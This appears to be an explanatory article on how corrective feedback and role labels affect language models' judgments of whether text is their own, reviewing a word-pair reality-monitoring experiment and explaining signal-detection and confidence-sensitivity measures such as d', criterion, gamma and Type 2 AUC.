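# How Feedback Changes Language Models' Judgments of Their Own Outputs and of Items Supplied by Others

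## Own outputs, supplied items and feedback

People use large language models to judge text as well as write it, for example to check an answer, estimate the probability that it is correct, or identify who wrote it. The text may be the model's own earlier output, or it may come from a user, a program or another model. Researchers have found that a model often judges the two differently, and that feedback, meaning a message about how an earlier response turned out, can change these judgments. In some cases feedback reverses them, so that the model does worse than chance or is more confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

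An *own item* is a word, answer, claim or action that the model produced, and a *supplied item* is one that came from outside the model. *Self-evaluation* is the model's judgment of an own item, and *external evaluation* is the model's judgment of a supplied item.

In a small experiment reported in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six models a series of word pairs in one long conversation. In half of the pairs the second word was missing, and the model had to think up a single English word it had not used before. In the other half both words were present, and the model had to copy the second. Given "doctor" and a blank, a model might write "nurse"; given "bread" and "butter", it should write "butter". After 10 or 20 pairs, the experimenters showed the model only the first word of a pair and asked whether the second had been "external"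 (provided in the task) or "internal" (imagined by the model), and how confident it was on a scale from 1 to 6. The choice between "external" and "internal" is a *source judgment*. In one version of the experiment, each new question came with *corrective feedback*, a note on whether the previous answer was right.

This sounds trivial for a machine. The conversation is still there, and the answer to every question is in it.

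### The transcript and its role labels

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software builds the sequence by joining all the messages so far and putting a *role label* before each one. The label assigns the text that follows to the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, the assistant (the model) or a tool (a program that the model has called). Developers call the pattern of labels a chat template. The model computes a likely next token, the software appends it, and this repeats until the reply is complete. When the user answers, the longer sequence becomes the input for the next reply. The model therefore receives its own earlier words as input, like any other text in the conversation, and has no separate record of them.

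A model can tell who wrote a text only from the labels, the wording, or internal traces of having produced it.

Developers control the labels and can put any text in the assistant's slot. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) used this freedom in an experiment for *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They placed a wrong claim, such as a false product in a sum, in the model's own reasoning. They then showed a copy of it as a user's message, a calculator's response, or an entry in a memory block inside the system message. An automatic check confirmed that the claim was byte-for-byte identical each time. The experimenters had planted the claim in the "own" reasoning, so it was the model's by label only.

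Training also affects how much weight a model gives each label. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on an instruction hierarchy, in which developers train models to rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output. The available labels vary between models. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, has no tool label, so Chen and colleagues could not run their calculator condition on it.

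In the word-pair task, the model wrote out every second word, including the ones it copied, so the assistant label alone does not show whether the model copied a word or came up with it. To answer correctly, the model has to find the user message that contained the first word, one message before its own reply, and check whether a word or a blank appeared beside it.

The wording of a pair is a weaker clue to whether a model completed or copied it. Ranjan and colleagues had models rate how related the two words in each pair were, from 0 to 100. On average, the models rated pairs they had completed about 13 points higher than pairs they had copied, as would be expected if a model fills a blank with the closest associate it has. A model judging the pairs could therefore take a very closely related pair for its own, but it would often be wrong because the copied pairs also came from lists of related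 words.

Internal traces are harder to identify. At each position in the sequence, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. A selection step outside the network then picks one, which is fed back as input. The network therefore has no record of having chosen a word, only the state just before it, in which that word was more or less probable. That state would be the same if someone else typed the word in the same place. Ranjan and colleagues always took the most probable token, so every word the models wrote had been highly probable. This included copied words, because a word that has just appeared in the user's message is easy to predict when the task is to repeat it.

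### Who wrote it, is it right, how sure are you

Experimenters ask a model three different questions about a piece of text, and treating the answer to one as the answer to another causes much confusion.

The question "Who produced this?" can usually be answered from the transcript, while "Is it correct?" depends on arithmetic, facts about the world or the rules of the task. In the word-pair experiment, correctness had a narrow meaning: a word the model produced itself counted as correct if it was a new English word, and a supplied word counted as correct if the model had copied it exactly. A confidence rating must refer to an answer to one of these two questions. In this experiment, the ratings refer to the model's judgment of who produced a word, not to whether "nurse" was a good word to put after "doctor".

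A model can correctly identify an answer as its own and still fail to notice that the answer is false. It can also mistake its own error for something the user told it, which gives it a reason to defend the error as a fact from outside. This danger motivated the study by Ranjan and colleagues. Chen and colleagues found that their models often reached the right final answer despite a false step planted in their reasoning, but did not point out that the step was false. Scoring only the final answers would suggest that the model had caught the error, while scoring only explicit corrections would suggest that it could not. Confidence can also vary independently of source attribution and error detection. Under feedback, one of the models Ranjan and colleagues studied got better at telling the sources apart but was more confident in its errors.

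The questions can also interfere with each other. Suppose a model has to copy "butter" but writes "jam". If it is later asked where the second word came from, the experimenters' scoring treats "external" as correct because they supplied a word. But the model made up the word in its reply. Ranjan and colleagues call such errors reading hallucinations and accept that they make the source question ill-posed. Any study of source judgments has to count them separately.

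### What feedback carries

Feedback reaches the model as more text in the same sequence, under one of the same labels. In the word-pair experiment, the next user message began with the feedback, followed by the new question. The system message also had three extra sentences telling the model that it would receive feedback and should use it, so the versions with and without feedback differ by slightly more than the feedback itself.

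The simplest form of feedback is a right/wrong label. How informative it is depends on the question. If there are two options, "wrong" identifies the correct answer, but if the question is open, such as a sum or a date, it rules out only one value. The next simplest form is a label that includes the correct answer.

In their discussion, Ranjan and colleagues describe their feedback as only a right/wrong label, but the message template in their supplement also gives the correct source ("Correct generation for 'Word_2' response was internal"). With only two options, the label already implies the correct source, but stating it may make a practical difference because the model no longer has to infer it. The message for a wrong answer also says that poor formatting might be to blame, which could lead the model to fix its formatting instead of changing its judgment.

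In the feedback version, the models also received feedback during the first phase, while they were still completing and copying words. The message after a copied word began by calling the last item "a perceived trial type", and the messages after a blank followed an analogous pattern. If those messages also named the trial type, the transcript explicitly stated the source of each pair, in addition to showing the blank or the word itself. This makes poor performance under feedback more surprising and counts against any explanation that rests on missing information.

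During the test, feedback on the judge's answer for "bread" is no evidence about "doctor". The judge can learn only general things from a series of verdicts, such as what the two options mean and whether it has been choosing one of them too often. Neither gives it a reason to do worse than guessing.

Advice from another agent, a person or a second model, concerns the very item under judgment, and it may be wrong. Its value depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose a model gets 70% of some two-option questions right and an adviser, whose errors are independent of the model's, gets 80% right. When the two disagree, the probability that the model's answer is the correct one is

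0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.37,

and the model should switch. If the adviser is right only 60% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.61, and the model should keep its answer with less confidence than before. Two things can go wrong here: the model can misjudge the adviser, or it can misjudge itself.

A user's objection ("I don't think that's right") often contains no alternative answer and no reason. It is evidence against the answer only to the extent that users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. If they objected to both equally often, the model should change neither its answer nor its confidence. In practice, an objection is presumably some evidence, but much weaker than a verdict from someone who has the answer key, even when the two messages are worded almost identically.

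An error message from a program is among the most reliable kinds of feedback, but it establishes only that the code failed and, usually, where. The repaired code may run without errors and still not do what the user wanted. In the earlier work that Chen and colleagues review, models that corrected themselves usually had an outside signal of this kind, either from a tool or from running the code.

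### Reality monitoring in people

The word-pair task comes from psychology. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the term *reality monitoring* in 1981. According to the encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring*, they wanted to explain how people distinguish memories of what they thought or imagined from memories of what they perceived, and why they sometimes confuse the two.

Johnson and Raye started from the premise that a memory has no tag giving its source, so people infer the source from what the memory is like. A memory of something seen or heard tends to have more sensory detail and more information about the time and place of the event. A memory of something imagined tends to hold more traces of the mental work that produced it, which Johnson and Raye called cognitive operations. These differences hold only on average, so people can mistake the source when an imagined event is remembered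 like a perceived one, or the reverse. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in which people who imagined words in the voice of a speaker they had been listening to were more likely to believe later that they had heard those words than people who imagined them in their own voice. People weigh these features quickly, but they can also check a memory more slowly against other knowledge, such as a train ticket in a coat pocket, which is good evidence that the journey took place.

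Garrison and colleagues ran the human version of the task with 45 volunteers and 288 familiar pairs such as "Bacon and Eggs". The volunteers saw or heard either the whole pair or only its first half, which they completed themselves, and they said the pair either aloud or silently. Later they got the first word and had to answer "perceived", "imagined" or "new". Mistaking an imagined word for a perceived one made up a larger share of all errors than the reverse, whether the volunteers had seen or heard the pairs and whether they had said them aloud or silently. Psychologists call this *externalization bias*. One explanation is that people expect to remember the effort of producing something, so when they remember none, they conclude that it must have come from someone else. Johnson and Raye called this the "it had to be you" effect.

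The human data also show that remembering an item is different from remembering its source. When the volunteers had heard the pairs rather than read them, they recognized the pairs they had completed at least as well as those they had heard whole. But they were worse at identifying the words they had supplied as their own than when they had read the pairs. Garrison and colleagues attribute this to inner speech, which is more like heard speech than like print.

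The models could answer only "external" or "internal", whereas the volunteers could answer "new", which let the experimenters tell a forgotten pair from a misattributed one. The larger difference is that chat transcripts are full of source tags, and Johnson and Raye set out to explain how people tell where a memory came from without them. Ranjan and colleagues read their results as an extension of the human framework, but a model that looked up the earlier message would not need to infer its source from the quality of a memory. The framework might explain a model's answers only if the model fails to do this lookup.

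In people, feedback on source judgments seems to help. In a conference poster, *Reality Monitoring, Fast and Slow*, Ranjan and Odegaard (2024) reported that volunteers given feedback on their accuracy identified imagined items better than those given feedback on their speed, and were also better at judging their own performance on these items. The abstract gives no figures, and comparing accuracy feedback with speed feedback is a weaker test than comparing it with no feedback. Still, the result is what one would expect if people can use corrections. In the later experiment with language models, accuracy feedback lowered one model's source judgments to below chance.

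## How to tell a reversed judgment from a poor one

Scoring below chance, as one model did under feedback in the word-pair experiment, differs from judging badly because the answers still carry information. If a judge gets 30% of two-option questions right, anyone who knows this can take the opposite of each answer and be right 70% of the time. Doing the same with a judge that gets 50% right still gives 50%.

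Researchers use words like "reversal" and "inversion" for at least four different results:

- **The better-judged source changes.** In one condition the model identifies own items more accurately than supplied items, and in another condition it does better on supplied items. Ranjan and colleagues found this when they moved the source question from directly after each pair to the end of the list.
- **Response inversion.** The model's source judgments are wrong more often than chance.
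- **Confidence inversion.** The model gives higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones.
- **The verdict changes with the stated owner.** The model accepts a claim under one role label and rejects the identical claim under another. Chen and colleagues designed their label swaps to detect changes of this kind.

Any of these can occur without the others. For example, a model can go from judging its own items more accurately than supplied ones to the reverse while its overall accuracy stays the same.

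### Sensitivity and criterion

Percent correct depends both on how well a judge can tell the sources apart and on which answer it tends to give. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example from radiology. Around 1949, radiologists were troubled to find that colleagues sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. They disagreed partly because some were readier than others to call an image abnormal. Two radiologists can disagree for this reason even if they can tell normal from abnormal images equally well.

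Signal detection theory gives each factor its own number. For source judgments, let H be the share of own items that the judge calls own, and F the share of supplied items that it calls own. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where d' is the judge's sensitivity and c its criterion, or leaning.

The function z converts a proportion to the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with that proportion of the area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the mean, so z(0.5) = 0. The value of z(0.7) is about 0.52, and z(0.3) is about −0.52. The same change in a proportion changes z more when the proportion is near 0 or 1. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25 to z, while going from 89% to 99% adds 1.10.

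The formulas come from simple assumptions about how a judge decides. Each item gives the judge some evidence that the item is its own. The amount of evidence follows a bell curve centred on 0 for supplied items, and a curve of the same width centred on d' for own items. The judge answers "own" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold k. F is the area under the supplied curve above k, so z(F) = −k, and H is the area under the own curve above k, so z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d'. The formula for c gives k − d'/2, which is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between the curves' centres. The judge leans towards "supplied" when c is positive and towards "own" when c is negative.

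The formulas work for any two-way decision. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies them to a model's decision whether to act. H is the rate at which the model acts when it should, and F is the rate at which it acts when it should not.

The better-judged source may change only because the judge's response bias, c, has changed. Suppose a judge sees equal numbers of its own items and supplied items, and calls 90% of its own items and 40% of the supplied ones "own". It is then right about 90% of its own items and 60% of the supplied ones. After a change in the prompt, it calls 60% of its own items and 10% of the supplied ones "own", so it is right about 60% of its own items and 90% of the supplied ones. The better-judged source has changed, but overall accuracy is still 75% and sensitivity, d', is still 1.53, while c has moved from −0.51 to 0.51.

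A judge can score below 50% on one source without response inversion. A judge that calls 30% of its own items and 1% of supplied items "own" is wrong about most of its own items, yet its d' is about 1.8. It gets roughly 65% right overall, while a judge with the same d' and no bias toward either answer would get 82%. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* makes the general point that an extreme bias can keep percent correct low even when d' is high.

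All this assumes that the two curves are normal and equally wide. If they are not, d' changes with the judge's leaning, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no answers alone cannot test the assumption. *Represented but misread* (2026) provides some direct evidence for language models, from experiments that changed prompts in ways meant to shift which answer a model favours. In the 14 comparisons free of floor or ceiling effects, the criterion moved reliably every time, while d' moved reliably in only 3, and the average size of the change in d' was 0.10. The formulas seem to work reasonably well here, although a difference of 0.1 in d' between two prompts is too small to support much of a conclusion.

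The same result means that c depends on both the model and its prompt. Feedback is part of the prompt, so we should expect it to shift c somewhat.

Leaning toward one answer can also be sensible. If a judge learns that most items are supplied, it should answer "supplied" more readily. When the models in *Represented but misread* were told how common one kind of item was, the base models (those without the later training that makes a model an assistant) adjusted their answers too little, while two of the three post-trained models adjusted them too much.

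### Four judges

Consider four judges that each see 10 own items and 10 supplied items.

| Judge | Own items called "own" | Supplied items called "own" | Correct | d' | c | Information per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 | 0.12 bits |
| B | 3 | 7 | 30% | −1.05 | 0 | 0.12 bits |
| C | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 1.69 | 0 |

A and B are equally informative. Before a judge answers, an item is equally likely to be own or supplied, which is one bit of uncertainty. When A answers "own", the probability that the item is own rises to 0.7, and the remaining uncertainty is

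−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits.

A's answer therefore removes about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. When B answers "own", the probability that the item is its own falls to 0.3, which leaves the same 0.88 bits. Someone who takes B's answers at face value will do worse than by tossing a coin. To use them, a person first has to learn from items whose source is already known that B's answers are inverted.

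C and D both get 50% right, and their answers give no information about whether an item is own or supplied. When C answers "own", the item is equally likely to be either, and D answers "supplied" every time. The two judges have the same percent correct and the same d'. They differ only in c, which shows an extreme leaning for D and none for C.

According to Stanislaw and Todorov, a negative d' can result from sampling error or from response confusion, in which a person answers "yes" to mean "no" and vice versa. Sampling error is a serious problem in short lists. If a judge guesses at random on 5 own and 5 supplied items, its d' will be negative in about 38% of runs, so one negative run is no evidence of inversion. Ranjan and colleagues ran each model 200 times in each condition, and over that many runs a random guesser's average d' should rarely be more than about 0.1 from zero.

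With feedback, a judge can also score below chance without remembering the items. Suppose a list contains 5 own and 5 supplied items in random order, and the feedback names the correct source after each answer. A judge might choose whichever source has been correct more often so far. Because each own item that appears leaves fewer own items to come, this judge would get only about 35% right, and its d' would average about −0.8 after the correction for short lists. The strongest inversion that Ranjan and colleagues report for lists of this length is −0.95, which is not much lower.

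So B's 0.12 bits could come from the make-up of the list rather than from any trace of who produced the word. An experimenter could rule this out by choosing the source of each test item with a separate coin toss, which would make the running tally useless.

### Short lists limit d'

Judge D in the table never answers "own", so its H and F are both 0. The formulas break down in this case because z(0) is minus infinity. They also break down for a judge that gets everything right, since z(1) is infinite.

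*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compares two ways to correct proportions of 0 and 1. Under the *log-linear* rule, the analyst adds 0.5 to the number of "own" answers for each source and 1 to the number of items, whether or not the proportion is extreme. D's two proportions become 0.5/11, or about 0.045, which gives a d' of 0 and a c of 1.69. Under the 1/(2N) rule, where N is the number of items, the analyst changes only proportions of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N). In Hautus's simulations, the 1/(2N) rule could make d' too high or too low. The log-linear rule's estimates were usually closer to the true d', and their average was always too low.

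Ranjan and colleagues use the log-linear rule, which pulls d' towards zero. Judge A's d' falls from 1.05 to 0.95, and judge B's rises from −1.05 to −0.95. With equal numbers of own and supplied items, the rule cannot turn a positive d' negative, so it cannot produce an inversion.

The correction limits how high d' can go, and the limit rises with the number of items per source. With 5 items per source, a judge that makes no mistakes gets a corrected H of 5.5/6 and a corrected F of 0.5/6, so its d' is about 2.77. With 10 items per source, an equally accurate judge gets 10.5/11 and 0.5/11, so its d' is about 3.38.

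The two list lengths in the word-pair experiment have these ceilings, so their d' values are not directly comparable. If a model scores higher on the longer list, the correction may account for part of the gain. A lower score on the longer list is stronger evidence of a real difference, because the correction allows higher scores on that list. The problem can also arise within a single experiment if conditions have different numbers of trials. In *Joint attention supports working memory when gaze cues are reliable and task-relevant*, a study of human working memory, the highest possible d' under the 1/(2N) rule was about 3.18 in one condition and 1.93 in another.

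A related difficulty arises when a judge gets every item from one source right. In the version of the task where Ranjan and colleagues asked about each pair straight away, every model identified all of its own words. H was therefore at its maximum for every model, so d' and c depended only on F. A model with a high d' in that version might be good at telling the sources apart, or it might just be less inclined to say "own". Ranjan and colleagues accept that the two explanations can't be separated in that version.

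### Confidence on right and wrong answers

Psychologists call a judgment about an item a Type 1 judgment, and a judgment about whether that first judgment was right a Type 2 judgment. The measures d' and c describe Type 1 judgments, so to detect confidence inversion, an analyst has to compare a judge's confidence in its right answers with its confidence in its wrong ones.

Say a judge gives five answers and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 6. Three answers are right, with ratings of 6, 5 and 3. Two are wrong, with ratings of 5 and 2. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one makes six pairs:

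| | Wrong answer rated 5 | Wrong answer rated 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer rated 6 | right one higher | right one higher |
| Right answer rated 5 | tie | right one higher |
| Right answer rated 3 | wrong one higher | right one higher |

The *Goodman–Kruskal gamma* ignores ties. It is the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating, minus the number in which the wrong answer does, divided by the sum of the two:

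gamma = (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6

It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the judge tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

*Type 2 AUC* counts each tie as half:

Type 2 AUC = (4 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.75

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a dataset of answers and confidence ratings from 33 language models, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative, and values below 0.5 suggest that it is inverted, with wrong answers tending to have higher confidence than right ones.

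AUC stands for "area under the curve". In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) draw the curve by treating each rating in turn as the cut-off for "high confidence" and plotting the share of right answers above the cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it. For the five answers here, the area under the curve is again 0.75. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measures confidence by the average log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of its answer, so a stated rating is not required.

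Ties can make the two measures very different. Suppose four right answers have ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6, and one wrong answer has a rating of 5. Three of the four pairs are ties. Gamma ignores ties, so it uses only the remaining pair and equals 1, while type 2 AUC is 0.625. Short lists and coarse scales produce many such cases. Ranjan and colleagues also apply Fisher's transformation to gamma before averaging it. That transformation is infinite at 1 and −1, so their averages partly depend on how the analysis handles those values. Fleming and Lau also object that gamma changes with a judge's general tendency to give high or low ratings.

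If every answer is right, there are no wrong answers to pair them with, so both measures become zero divided by zero and are undefined. This happens to good models on easy tests. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) gives Type 2 AUCs from 0.644 to 0.919 for four of the five GPT models it compares, but none for GPT-5.5, apparently because of a ceiling effect.

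If every rating is the same, every pair is a tie and gamma is also undefined. The pair formula for Type 2 AUC would give 0.5, but Ranjan and colleagues record it as undefined because the ratings do not vary. A model that always answers "6" therefore drops out of the average, although its confidence is useless to anyone relying on it. In their experiment with delayed source questions, about 5,190 of 9,600 possible gamma values could not be computed.

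Type 2 AUC is also noisy in short runs. With six right answers and four wrong ones, a judge that rates at random will typically score about 0.2 above or below 0.5. Even in larger samples, a value slightly below 0.5 is usually due to chance. The *Atlas* describes the value of 0.485 for one model's answers to natural science questions this way.

Overconfidence is a separate problem from confidence inversion. A judge that is right 60% of the time, and rates its right answers 6 and its wrong answers 5, is overconfident. But its Type 2 AUC is 1, because the ratings separate right from wrong perfectly. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) distinguishes calibration, which concerns the level of confidence, from metacognitive sensitivity, which concerns this separation. Users can learn to interpret a poorly calibrated judge's ratings, but if its metacognitive sensitivity is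 zero, the ratings can't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Telling a reversed judgment from a poor one requires both d' and Type 2 AUC. If a judge is usually more confident when it is right, and something swaps its two answers without changing its confidence ratings, its d' should change sign. Its confident right answers also become confident wrong ones, so a Type 2 AUC of 0.7 becomes 0.3. If d' is negative but Type 2 AUC stays above 0.5, the judge makes more errors than a guesser would but is less confident in them than in its right answers, so this kind of swap cannot be the explanation. If d' is positive but Type 2 AUC is below 0.5, as Ranjan and colleagues found in one model, the answers are informative but the confidence ratings are misleading.

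Smaller changes in Type 2 AUC are harder to interpret because the measure depends on d' and c as well as on how well the judge monitors itself. A judge that is guessing can't tell which of its guesses are right. Fleming and Lau recommend meta-d', the d' that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d' by the actual d' shows how much of the available evidence the ratings reflect. However, this ratio becomes erratic when d' is close to zero, as it was without feedback for most of the models in the word-pair experiment.

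### One text with two stated owners

To test whether a model's verdict depends on whose work an item is said to be, an experimenter swaps the label and compares the verdicts before and after. Some verdicts would change after any small edit to the prompt, so the experimenter also measures how often a harmless edit changes them, as a baseline. Determining which of the two verdicts was right requires an answer key.

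Signal detection theory applies here too, with H as the share of false claims that the model flags and F as the share of true claims that it flags by mistake. Suppose a model flags 60% of false claims when they are labeled as a user's, but only 30% when they are labeled as its own. If F also falls, from 20% to 5%, then d' is about 1.1 under both labels, and the model has only become more reluctant to flag claims labeled as its own. If F stays at 20%, d' drops from about 1.1 to 0.3, and the model has become worse at telling false claims from true ones. An experiment that uses only false claims would find the same 30-point fall in both cases.

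## Source-memory tests: did the model write the word or read it?

In their word-pair experiment, Ranjan and colleagues asked the source question either along with the pair or after a whole list of pairs. The models did far worse when the question came after the list, although earlier messages showed which words the experimenters had supplied.

### Six models and three formats

The experimenters tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Four are versions of Google's Gemma 3. Two of these have 12 billion parameters and two have 27 billion, and Google made one of each size with quantization-aware training (QAT), which prepares a model to run with its parameters stored at low precision. The other two are Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, and Llama 4 16x17B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only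 some of its sub-networks. Llama 4 has the most parameters of the six but uses fewer per token than Llama 3.3.

The word pairs came from 36 lists that psychologists use to study false memories. The words in each list relate to one missing word, as "bed", "rest" and "awake" relate to "sleep". People who study such a list often remember the missing word too.

In the *single-turn* format, the model received one pair and gave a single reply with four parts: the second word, a rating of how related the two words were, the source judgment, and its confidence. Each pair started a new conversation. In the *trial-chain* format, the model gave these parts in four successive replies, so it judged the source two replies after writing the word. It could see its earlier replies for that pair but no other pairs. Experiment 1 used both formats. Each model judged 144 of its own items and 144 supplied items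 in each format, for a total of 3,456 items across all models.

Experiment 2 used the delayed format, which Ranjan and colleagues call the *episodic chain*. They label the lists of 10 and 20 pairs "20" and "40" because they count every message in both the study phase and the test. They ran each model 200 times with feedback and 200 times without at each list length, for a total of 4,800 runs and 72,000 source judgments.

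### What the models received

The experimenters wrote all messages in JSON, a format that puts labeled pieces of text in braces. For an own item, the study message looked like this:

`{"Word_Pair": {"word_1": "sandpaper", "word_2": "________"}}`

For a supplied item, the second word was there:

`{"Word_Pair": {"word_1": "sugar", "word_2": "sweet"}}`

Ranjan and colleagues ran the task with PsychScanner, a Python package they wrote for giving psychological tests to language models. Its tutorial *Reality Monitoring Task* includes the start of a run from the study, dated 1 November 2025. Gemma 3 12B filled the blank after "sandpaper" with "rough" and rated the pair 75 out of 100 for relatedness. It then copied "sweet" after "sugar", filled the blank after "suburb" with "residential", and copied "cushion" after "chair".

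For the test, the software replaced the system message with new instructions but kept the rest of the conversation. Each test message contained only the first word of a pair:

`{"Test_Word": "sandpaper"}`

The reply had only two fields, one for the source and one for the confidence rating, so the model had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

In the feedback version, each message began with a three-part report on the previous answer. If the model had misjudged an item it had generated itself, the first part began "INCORRECT: Correct generation for 'Word_2' response was internal". The second part confirmed that the rating was within the allowed range, and the third repeated that the answer was incorrect and told the model to follow the instructions more closely.

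This wording is confusing. The message refers to a "Word_2" response, but during the test the model had written only a judgment, not a second word. The correct source comes right after the words "INCORRECT: Correct generation", so a model could mistake "internal" for the wrong answer. Because the confidence rating was always within range, every report on a wrong judgment also contained a sentence beginning "CORRECT". The developers have since changed the first part in their tutorial to the clearer "The correct 'Judgment' was 'internal'".

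### Asking straight away

Every model scored perfectly on its own items in Experiment 1, but this is weak evidence about source memory because the word was in the same reply or two replies earlier.

Results for supplied items varied much more. Llama 3.3 got 94.4% right in the single-turn format and 100% in the trial chain. Gemma 3 12B got only 47.9% right in the trial chain. The strongest predictor of a wrong source judgment was a *copying error*, such as writing "jam" for "butter" (Ranjan and colleagues call this a reading hallucination). In their regression, a copying error made the odds of a correct source judgment about 46 times lower.

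Many of these wrong judgments are defensible, because a miscopied word is the model's own. Ranjan and colleagues conclude that source judgment is largely intact in this experiment once copying errors are excluded.

That conclusion doesn't hold for Gemma 3 12B. In the single-turn format, it miscopied 91 of 144 supplied words but correctly identified the source of the other 53. In the trial chain, it miscopied only 15, but it claimed to have made up 60 of the 129 words it had correctly copied from the user's message two replies earlier. The regression predicts 90.9% accuracy for this model on correctly copied words, but its raw accuracy across the two formats is 67% (122 of 182).

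Across all six models, splitting the task into separate messages reduced the odds of a copying error to about a sixth. But with copying errors held constant, it also reduced the odds of a correct source judgment by about 70%. A gap of two replies was enough to make source judgments harder for some models.

The gap could also reverse the relationship between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In the single-turn format, Gemma 3 12B tended to be more confident when it was correct, with a gamma of 0.77. In the trial chain, its gamma was −0.28, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. This reversal happened without any feedback. Gamma was undefined for several other models.

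### Asking after the list

In the delayed format without feedback, the models were right about 76.3% of supplied items and 38.5% of their own. This reversed the earlier pattern, in which they judged their own items more accurately. No model was still perfect on its own items, and in one condition a model got just 3% of them right.

Ranjan and colleagues explain this with Johnson and Raye's theory, arguing that the richer detail of supplied items should matter more once the word is no longer close by. If that were the main reason, the models should still have been able to tell the two sources apart, but d' was near zero for most of them. These models answered "external" often, and about equally often for both sources, which makes accuracy high on supplied items and low on their own.

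Gemma 3 27B QAT is the clearest case. In 376 of its 400 runs without feedback, it answered "external" for all of its own items.

Llama 3.3 was the exception, with an average d' of 2.01 on 10-pair lists and 1.62 on 20-pair lists. The drop is probably real, since longer lists have the higher ceiling. This one model can account for nearly all of the group's above-chance performance. If Llama 3.3 was right 90% of the time and the other five models guessed, the average would be

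(90 + 5 × 50) / 6 ≈ 56.7%,

and the observed average over both sources was 57.4%.

Even Llama 3.3, the best model in the study, was less dependable than its average suggests. Without feedback, its d' on 10-pair lists averaged 2.01, with a standard error of 0.11 over 200 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.11 × √200 ≈ 1.6. Since d' could not exceed 2.77, the runs could vary this much only if some had a d' of about −0.9 or lower, which means the model got most of its answers wrong in those runs.

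### Feedback and copying errors

With feedback, accuracy fell to 56.5% on supplied items and rose to 56.7% on own items, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. These averages fit a shift in the models' preference between the two answers better than they fit Ranjan and colleagues' suggestion that feedback also improved the judgment of own items. If the averages are treated as one judge's scores, the ability to tell the sources apart (d') changes only slightly, from 0.42 without feedback to 0.33 with it, while the preference for answering "external" (c) drops from 0.50 to 0. The averages hide the fact that individual models changed in opposite directions.

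Feedback also made the models worse at copying. It multiplied the odds of a copying error by 3.72 on 10-pair lists and by about 5.7 on 20-pair lists. At the 10-pair ratio, a model that miscopied 5% of words without feedback would miscopy about 16% with it. The odds also varied greatly by model. Llama 3.3's were about 1/500 of Gemma 3 12B's, while those of the QAT version of Gemma 3 12B were 2.64 times the original's.

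It is strange that feedback had this effect, since the word to copy was always in the latest message. Feedback may have drawn the models' attention to the rule about inventing a new word, and some models may then have applied the rule to pairs they were supposed to copy. Ranjan and colleagues did not test this.

Copying errors do not explain the poor source judgments in the delayed format. Without feedback, the models judged the source correctly for 79.1% of correctly copied words and 67.9% of miscopied ones. With feedback, they did so for 53.4% of correctly copied words and 58.8% of miscopied ones, so excluding the miscopied words would slightly lower their accuracy with feedback.

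Confidence did little to help identify either kind of mistake. In Experiment 1, models were less confident after a copying error, but this difference disappeared in Experiment 2. Within runs that had both right and wrong source judgments, average confidence on the six-point scale was 0.06 points higher for right judgments without feedback and 0.06 points lower with it. Both differences are tiny, though statistically reliable because there are so many runs. Confidence depended much more on which model was answering. Llama 4 never used the highest rating in 12,000 judgments, and Gemma 3 27B QAT used the lowest only three times in 12,000.

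### Two models that feedback changed in opposite ways

With feedback on 10-pair lists, Gemma 3 12B had an average d' of −0.95 (standard error 0.02). At that d', a judge that leans towards neither answer would be correct about 32% of the time. This share is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of d'/2, or −0.475.

The true share is slightly lower because of the log-linear correction. Each of these lists had five own and five supplied items. Suppose that in one run the model called two of the own items and four of the supplied items "internal", so that it was right three times out of ten. The corrected proportions are 2.5/6 and 4.5/6, and

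d' = z(0.417) − z(0.75) ≈ −0.21 − 0.67 = −0.88.

If the model had called only one of its own items "internal", it would have been right twice and its d' would have been −1.35. The average of −0.95 is close to the d' for three right out of ten.

Feedback made Llama 3.3 more accurate. Its average d' on 10-pair lists rose from 2.01 to 2.28, which corresponds to roughly one mistake per run. The standard error fell from 0.11 to 0.04, so the runs varied much less. At least part of the improvement probably came from fewer runs in which the model got most answers wrong.

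At the same time, Llama 3.3's Type 2 AUC fell to 0.34. When a correct judgment was paired with an incorrect one, the incorrect one had the higher confidence about two-thirds of the time, counting ties as half. Anyone who checked only the model's low-confidence judgments would have tended to check correct ones and miss errors. However, this figure combines the model's own items with supplied ones. For supplied items alone, the link between confidence and correctness became stronger under feedback.

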